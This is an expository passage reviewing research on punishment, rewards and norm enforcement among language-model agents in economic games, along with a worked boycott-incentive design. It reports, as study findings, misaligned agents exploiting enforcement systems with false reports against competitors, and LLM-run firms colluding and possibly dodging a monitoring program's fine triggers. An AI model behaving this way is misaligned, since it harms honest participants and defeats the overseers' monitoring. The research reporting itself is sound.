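Supporting punishers only makes sense if their punishment helps the group, and punishment by language models often hasn't. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 openly available models in several games, including a public goods game with the same endowment, group size and rates as the example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev. For nine of the models, he could compare final contributions with and without punishment. Punishment significantly lowered contributions for four of the nine, in one case by about half of the endowment.

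Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishing. Punishment may have discouraged contributions, or low contributions may have led agents to punish more. Some models also had little room to improve. Without punishment, five of the 11 models with complete data were contributing about 90% or more by the last round, whereas people's contributions usually decline.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a human experiment with language models of various sizes. The option to punish had raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Models that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, which may explain why punishment backfired, since it gave them a reason to contribute less.

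People also punish high contributors, often in revenge, but these agents did not seem to retaliate. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave in the next. Dev would therefore be less likely to take revenge on Ann in such a group. But if Ann were one of these agents, she might fine Ben for contributing, and a reward for punishing would encourage her to do it again.

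Agents can also use enforcement for their own ends. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied language-model agents that competed for rewards under various enforcement systems. Misaligned agents, whose goals conflicted with the purpose of the group's rules, exploited simple systems to gain an advantage over competitors, even without being trained or prompted to do so. Systems held up better if they estimated each agent's reliability over time and increased the penalty for repeated misbehaviour.

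### Whether language models trust punishers

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) repeated part of Jordan and colleagues' experiment on whether people trust third-party punishers, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for every role. One agent saw a second agent keep all of its $10 and could spend $2 to take $6 from the second agent. A third agent then learned what the first had done and decided how much to entrust to it.

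With only a basic prompt, every agent punished. Cross and colleagues then gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities, and some of them stopped punishing. The researchers could now compare trust in punishers and non-punishers, but the agents trusted both almost equally. They trusted punishers more only after the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person the partner was and how the partner might respond.

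| | People | Agents with the added prompt | Agents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45% | 41% | 48% |
| Returned by punishers | 45% | 55% | 59% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% | 49% |

Punishers were more trustworthy with or without the added prompt, so agents without the prompt ignored useful information. The difference is unsurprising, because the same personality description influenced both whether an agent punished and how much it returned. Each agent had also described its approach to trust and fairness, as opposed to maximizing its own payoff, before deciding.

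The amounts agents sent also varied much less than the amounts people sent. For amounts sent to punishers, the standard deviation was about 13 percentage points for agents, compared with 37 for people. A model can therefore reproduce the direction of an average effect without reproducing most of the differences between individuals.

When agents knew that nobody would learn of their decision, the share who punished fell from 65% to 49%. Batistoni and colleagues found a similar tendency in people, who spent more on punishing when a bystander would see it. But Cross and colleagues had added prompts until their agents reproduced the known results on trust, so a match with human behaviour comes partly from how they built the agents. They recommend testing the new prediction on people.

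### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes in the description of a game can affect models' behavior more than the incentives do. Bin Tareaf had two models replay a prisoner's dilemma with the two actions listed in the opposite order. Cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

Behaviour changed significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons when Bin Tareaf altered only how the information was presented, and in 56 of 111 when he altered the content, for instance by giving agents a selfish personality or describing the actions in moral terms. It may be reasonable for agents to respond to content, but an experimenter testing whether a model supports punishers still has to decide which description to use.

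Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made a similar check by presenting their game as a community project. Llama behaved as before. The share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69% to 46%, though this came from a single run. The researchers regard the main difference between the two models as robust because o1-mini still cooperated much less than Llama.

Models' predictions about people can also differ from how the models themselves act. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Right and Wrong* whether language models could predict how observers respond when someone breaks a social norm. The models overestimated punishment and underestimated tolerance and restraint. Yet the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* preferred rewards when they had to act. If an experimenter asks a model how a group would treat Ben for standing by, the answer may therefore be harsher than the model's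 own play would suggest.

### Recalling an experiment or responding to it

When a language model behaves like people in a famous experiment, it may be responding to the incentives in the same way, or it may be repeating a result from its training data. If the models in these studies had only repeated the best-known findings, they would have contributed more when punishment was available and punished more than they rewarded. Many did the opposite, so recall cannot explain all of the results.

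Recall of published research is harder to rule out where models and people agree. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of 11 models contributed close to the human average of half the endowment in the first round, but no model matched people in the last round. The models may have learned the usual starting point from published research, or they may have chosen half because it is an obvious compromise. Two of them contributed exactly half every time.

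Bin Tareaf tested for recall more directly by changing the payoffs of the ultimatum game, in which people often punish the proposer by rejecting offers below about a third of the total. In the altered game, responders who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should reject everything below 40. Offers between about 30 and 40 test for recall, because a responder who follows the familiar human pattern would accept them.

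Only one of the 12 models consistently rejected offers below 40 points and accepted the rest. It was also the only one specially trained in reasoning. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human pattern better than it fits the new incentive. Other models fit neither explanation. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

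The same method could test second-order punishment. An experimenter could set the payoffs so that punishing defectors harmed the group, and see whether agents still fined those who refused to punish. If they did, they would probably be following a familiar script about bystanders.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares punishing non-punishers with rewarding punishers or choosing them as partners, and no other study of artificial agents is known to do so. Such a study would need agents with stable names, a record of who punished whom, and a second stage in which agents could use any of these responses or none. These components already exist; *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), for example, describes a public goods game for language models with elected managers, in which the experimenter can adjust how visible punishment is.

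Another problem is the age of the models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their simulations between January and March 2025, and the other two 2025 studies used GPT-4o and Llama 3. Developers have since replaced all these models with more capable ones. Bin Tareaf's study is more recent, but he chose models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

It is hard to predict how newer models would behave, even if they reason more. On average, the reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* contributed less than the others, and the paper concludes that better reasoning may undermine cooperation. But o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At each higher setting, it also punished more relative to how much it rewarded, and lost more to punishment. The high setting had only one run, so this pattern may be chance. If it is real, more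 reasoning made o3-mini more cooperative and more willing to punish, but its agents earned less.

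## Fines or rewards: designing enforcement among artificial agents

Most of the human experiments measured how willing people are to fine non-punishers or reward punishers. That willingness matters less for artificial agents, because a program can impose the fines and pay the rewards, and developers can train agents to do both. People's reluctance to fine non-punishers is therefore a weak argument against such fines among machines. Designers need to know which incentive produces more enforcement once it is in place, and there is much less evidence on that. The experiments on punishment funds come closest to testing this, but none of them compared fining non-payers with rewarding payers. Even for first-order incentives, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of earlier research, does not find that either fines or rewards clearly work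 better.

Suppose 100 artificial agents trade services, each on behalf of a different owner. One danger is that an agent binds itself to a coercive threat, for instance by running code that will automatically flood a competitor's website with traffic unless the competitor pays. The agent can no longer back down, so its victim has a strong reason to give in. The other agents therefore agree to stop dealing with any agent that does this. But joining the boycott means giving up profitable trades, and some agents, the second-order free riders, keep trading with the threatener.

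### When joining the boycott pays

Let *c* be the profit that an agent gives up by joining the boycott. If it keeps trading instead, others notice with probability *q* and fine it *F*, so it loses *qF* on average. If it joins, others recognise this with probability *v* and reward it with *R*. It may also gain *V*, the value of being preferred as a partner later. Joining is then worth −*c* + *vR* + *V*, and trading on is worth −*qF*. An agent that cares only about its own earnings will join if

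*c* ≤ *qF* + *vR* + *V*

Suppose *c* is 4 points, *q* is 0.5, *v* is 0.8 and *V* is zero. A fine of 8 is enough without a reward, because 0.5 × 8 = 4. A reward of 5 is enough without a fine, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. A fine of 4 combined with a reward of 2.5 is also enough, because 0.5 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4.

These incentives are equally strong, but the fine leaves the enforcer worse off. Whether an agent joins the boycott or keeps trading, it loses an average of 4 points under the fine and nothing under the reward. If agents are free to leave the agreement, rewards give them more reason to stay.

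Designers should probably not count on *V*. The human evidence on whether people prefer punishers as partners is mixed, and language models seem to make poor use of reputations. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play several games in which each player gains by not cooperating. The models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without any help, 32% when they could see a new partner's recent moves, and 23% when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

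In theory, the extra information should have helped, because agents can't tell a boycotter from a cheat without knowing whom each refused to cooperate with. The drop from 32% to 23% is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the models used the information to identify enforcers. They even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

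*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or standing, so neither fines nor a bad reputation will necessarily deter them. This problem applies to *F*, *R* and *V* alike. Making agents value their own money could set them against their owners. The simplest solution may be to charge the owner, since an agent instructed to earn profits for its owner already has a reason to avoid the owner's losses. This suggestion comes from reasoning alone, and it fails if nobody can trace an agent to its owner.

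### What mistakes cost

Suppose agents make ten threats in a year, and the agreement assigns one agent, such as the threatener's main customer, to act on each. With a reward of 5, the expected bill is 10 × 0.8 × 5 = 40 points. This is a transfer, because the enforcers gain what others pay.

If fines work, every assigned agent acts, so any fine is a mistake. If the system wrongly fines 1% of the agents that complied, they lose 10 × 0.01 × 8 = 0.8 points in total. The group as a whole loses these points if fines destroy them, as in most of the experiments. If the points go into a common fund, only the wrongly fined agents lose.

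Suppose that all 99 other agents must join each boycott. The system then has to judge 990 decisions instead of 10, and wrongful fines rise to about 79 points. Rewards would rise to 3,960 points. The agents would also give up 3,960 points of profit if joining a boycott cost each of them 4. Requiring everyone to join is therefore expensive with either incentive, which is a reason to assign only as many enforcers as are needed to deter the threat. One may be too few, because in the Newcastle experiment a single third party did not make betrayal unprofitable.

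Mistakes also weaken the incentive. If the system fines compliant agents with probability *e*, the fine contributes only (*q* − *e*)*F* to the condition. An error rate of 1% raises the necessary fine from 8 to about 8.2, and an error rate of 25% doubles it to 16. False claims weaken rewards in the same way. If 40% of the agents that kept trading succeed in claiming the reward, the necessary reward doubles from 5 to 10.

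### Who pays for the rewards

If contributions are voluntary, each agent would rather let others supply the 40 points. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* describes this as the core problem with rewarding punishers.

A player who rewards help may benefit from being known to do so. Pal and Hilbe (2022), in *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, worked out when this benefit outweighs the cost of rewarding. In their model, one player can help another, who can then reward the helper. Let *b* be the value of the help, *γ* the cost of giving the reward, and *λ* the chance that a potential helper knows how the other player treats helpers. A player who always rewards help earns *b* − *γ*. A player who never does gets help only from those who don't know this, and so earns (1 − *λ*)*b* on average. Rewarding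 therefore earns more if *λ* is greater than *γ*/*b*.

Pal and Hilbe studied rewards for cooperators, not for punishers, but one can extend the idea to the boycott by treating it as help for the victim of the threat. If the boycott saves the victim 10 points and the victim gives 5 in return, rewarding is worthwhile for the victim if the agent deciding whether to join is more than 50% likely to know that the victim gives rewards. A public record of rewards would make agents more likely to know this.

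In larger groups, rewards can be so large that some players can leave the rewarding to others. Take a public goods game with four players in which each contributes 1 point or nothing and the experimenter doubles the fund. A player loses half a point by contributing, and the other three can each reward her. If each reward is worth between about 0.17 and 0.25 points, she gains by contributing only when all three reward her, so none of them can stop without putting the contributions at risk. If each reward is worth more than 0.25 points, two are enough, and the third player can stop giving them. In Pal and Hilbe's model, cooperation can survive when only some players give rewards, but those who give none earn more.

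The range of suitable rewards shrinks as the group grows. With 100 players, each reward must be worth at least 1/99 of the loss from contributing but less than 1/98. No designer could reliably set rewards that precisely. A compulsory levy seems safer for the trading agents, and 0.4 points from each would cover the 40 points. They could pay it in advance, as players did with the punishment funds. Experiments with those funds support making payment compulsory, but no experiment has used the money to reward punishers.

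Successful enforcement creates another problem, also seen in peer punishment. Once agents stop making threats, agents that would never join a boycott can spread unnoticed. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation*, found this problem in every system they modelled that used punishment but no first-order rewards. Cooperation lasted only if players also rewarded cooperators and had an incentive to do so. But as *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* points out, rewarding cooperators takes more resources as cooperation spreads.

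Designers could instead stage occasional threats to check which agents respond. Each test would need to involve only a few agents, but they would have to be unable to tell it from a real threat. None of the experiments in these sources tried staged threats.

Okada and colleagues' model also suggests that fines and rewards may suit different stages. Second-order punishments kept cooperation stable under a wider range of costs than second-order rewards. But when each point spent on an incentive had a large enough effect, the rewards needed fewer initial supporters. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* models a game that players could stay out of. A reward fund spread first and a punishment fund then replaced it, which did not happen without the rewards. Starting with rewards and moving to fines is therefore a reasonable plan, but the support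 for it comes from models in which players copy whoever earns more.

### Staged threats and false reports

A reward gives agents a reason to create offences. Two agents could arrange for one to announce a threat and the other to publicly boycott the first, then share the reward. They could profit even if the reward were set at 5, just enough to make up for the loss from a real boycott. If they never intended to trade with each other, they lose nothing from the boycott and gain 4 points on average from the reward.

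A deposit could make the trick unprofitable. If every agent deposits 6 points when it joins the market and forfeits them when the system confirms that it made a threat, the pair loses 6 points whenever it collects 5. The forfeited deposits could also fund genuine rewards. This remedy follows from the arithmetic, but these experiments did not test it. It also assumes that agents cannot avoid the forfeit, for example by never paying the deposit.

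Ye and Steinhardt found a related abuse in simulated markets where agents could report each other for breaking rules. In the trading example, such reports would determine *q*, the chance that others notice an agent that kept trading. In the simplest version of Ye and Steinhardt's system, any agent that another agent reported was permanently excluded. Half of the agents were language models trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to the markets. In two of three simulations, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones.

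In the third simulation, the agents fished in a shared lake, and the same models' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an agent there gains from removing someone who overfishes, whereas in the other two markets it gains from removing any competitor. Trading agents would often gain from removing any competitor too. For example, an agent that competes with a boycotter for customers would benefit from accusing it of secretly trading with the threatener.

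One remedy for false accusations is to punish the accusers. When Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model check each report and excluded agents whose reports it rejected, the system worked best in five of twelve settings. In all five, they had prompted the dishonest agents to abuse the reporting system. But the system also excluded honest agents that had made a mistake or whose accurate report the model had rejected. In one setting, it did worse than removing agents at random.

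The most reliable system gives every agent a credibility score and cuts it by a larger amount for each additional false report. Scores start at two-thirds. With the penalty factor set at 3, one false report cuts the score to one-third, and the agent needs six accurate reports to restore it. After two false reports, it needs 18. An agent with a low score stays in the market, but its accusations carry little weight. This system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so evidence from artificial agents supports the recommendation to use escalating penalties, though that evidence covers reports of first-order offences, not reports of agents that failed to punish.

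### When agents punish too much

If others rarely notice agents that keep trading, a designer may want to raise the fine, but a higher fine leads an agent to cut off a partner on weaker evidence of a threat. Suppose the partner is guilty with probability *p*, others notice continued trade with a guilty partner with probability *q*, the fine is *F*, and nobody penalises mistaken boycotts. The agent loses *pqF* on average if it keeps trading and 4 if it breaks off. If *q* is 0.5, a fine of 8 makes the agent break off only when it is certain of guilt. A fine of 16 lowers that threshold to a 50% chance of guilt, and a fine of 40 lowers it to 20%. Most of the partners it drops at a 20% chance of guilt would be innocent.

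Large rewards have the same effect if agents can collect them for punishing anyone. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports a repeated dictator game with 668 participants, in which some punishers earned 5 cents each time they took money from an allocator. The bonus raised the rate of punishment from 51% to 72% for allocators who kept everything, and from 8% to 23% for those who shared equally.

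The difference between these rates grew from 43 to 49 percentage points, so allocators had at least as much financial reason to share as before. Yet they began to share less as soon as paid punishers arrived, before anyone had punished them. In another experiment, a program always punished allocators who kept everything and never punished those who shared. Allocators who believed they faced a paid punisher still shared less, and the gap did not close over eight rounds.

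Restricting whom punishers could punish helped more than experience did. When allocators knew that the punisher could take money only from those who had kept everything, they shared more, and sharing increased most when the punisher was paid. For the trading agents, this suggests paying for a boycott only after confirming that its target made a threat. The evidence comes from people playing a single round. Artificial agents may not draw the same conclusions about a paid punisher's motives, but the rule would still remove the financial reason to boycott innocent agents.

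### Fines that protect a bad rule

As in Henrich and Boyd's model, the same incentives can enforce a harmful rule as firmly as a useful one. If the agreement defined threats broadly enough to include a customer's warning that it will buy from another supplier, a fine of 8 would also enforce a boycott of that customer.

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) found that people will enforce a harmful rule. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a public goods game in which each unit contributed returned only 0.8 units to the group. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish and 3.4 when they could. Players who could punish each earned 10.8 units less over the 20 rounds, not counting what they spent on punishing.

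In a second experiment, participants read the instructions and guessed how others would judge each level of contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although contributing nothing was best for the group. Some participants also saw the results of earlier rounds with punishment, and those who saw more punishment judged non-contributors more harshly. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that punishment can make a rule seem right.

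Abbink and colleagues studied first-order punishment, but second-order fines could make a bad rule harder to abandon because agents could no longer ignore it quietly. A voluntary reward fund would let them object by no longer paying into it. But rewards can also support wasteful enforcement, as they did in Horne's experiments. One precaution, based on reasoning rather than experiments, would be to let every fine for inaction expire after a fixed time unless the members renew it by secret vote.

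### Letting a program enforce the rule

These second-order incentives are necessary only if the agents have to do the enforcing. If one platform handled every trade, it could block the threatener, and no agent would have to be persuaded to give up a profit.

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested enforcement of this kind, though against a different offence. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and often colluded by taking one product each. In some runs, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspensions. Firms could also earn credits that reduced their fines. In 90 runs of each kind, severe collusion occurred in 50% of those without rules, 44% of those with only a written prohibition, and 5.6% of those with the program.

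Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state that sanctions deter collusion only if the chance of a sanction times its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. This is the same comparison as *c* ≤ *qF*, applied to the original offence. In practice, the threat of fines was not enough on its own to deter collusion. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or sanction. It also detected collusion partly by the same market measures that the researchers used to score the outcome. Some firms may therefore have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines while keeping profits high in another way.

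A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), proposes using such programs for many kinds of agents. Each program would apply a public chart that sets out what counts as evidence, which sanctions follow, and how an agent moves from one status to another. The programs would rely only on formal penalties, not on agents having absorbed a norm.

Agents can also write the rules themselves. Tewolde and colleagues let models propose contracts that moved points between players depending on what each did, vote on the proposals, and accept or reject the winning contract. The models achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation with these contracts, and 70% when they could delegate their moves to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. The trading agents could use such a contract to agree on *F* and *R* in advance. The experiment supports binding contracts over reliance on reputation,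 but it did not include contracts about punishing others.

Programs and contracts work only where they can control the trades, but a boycott may still be possible where agents deal with each other elsewhere. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), the RepuNet system raised cooperation among language-model agents in public goods games from 0.19 to 0.85 by combining reputations with the ability to cut ties with defectors. An agent probably loses little by leaving a partner that contributes nothing, but a threatener may be a good customer to everyone except its victim, so agents would still need a reason to give up the 4 points.

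The same paper reports a proof by Huang and colleagues that, if contracts cannot cover every situation, no system of incentives can completely close the gap between self-interested behaviour and what is best for the group. Agents instructed to maximise the group's welfare could close it. Developers could therefore train or instruct the trading agents to join boycotts even when the incentives would not be enough to make them do so. However, an owner who would rather keep the profitable trades could remove the instruction, and the other agents might not be able to tell.
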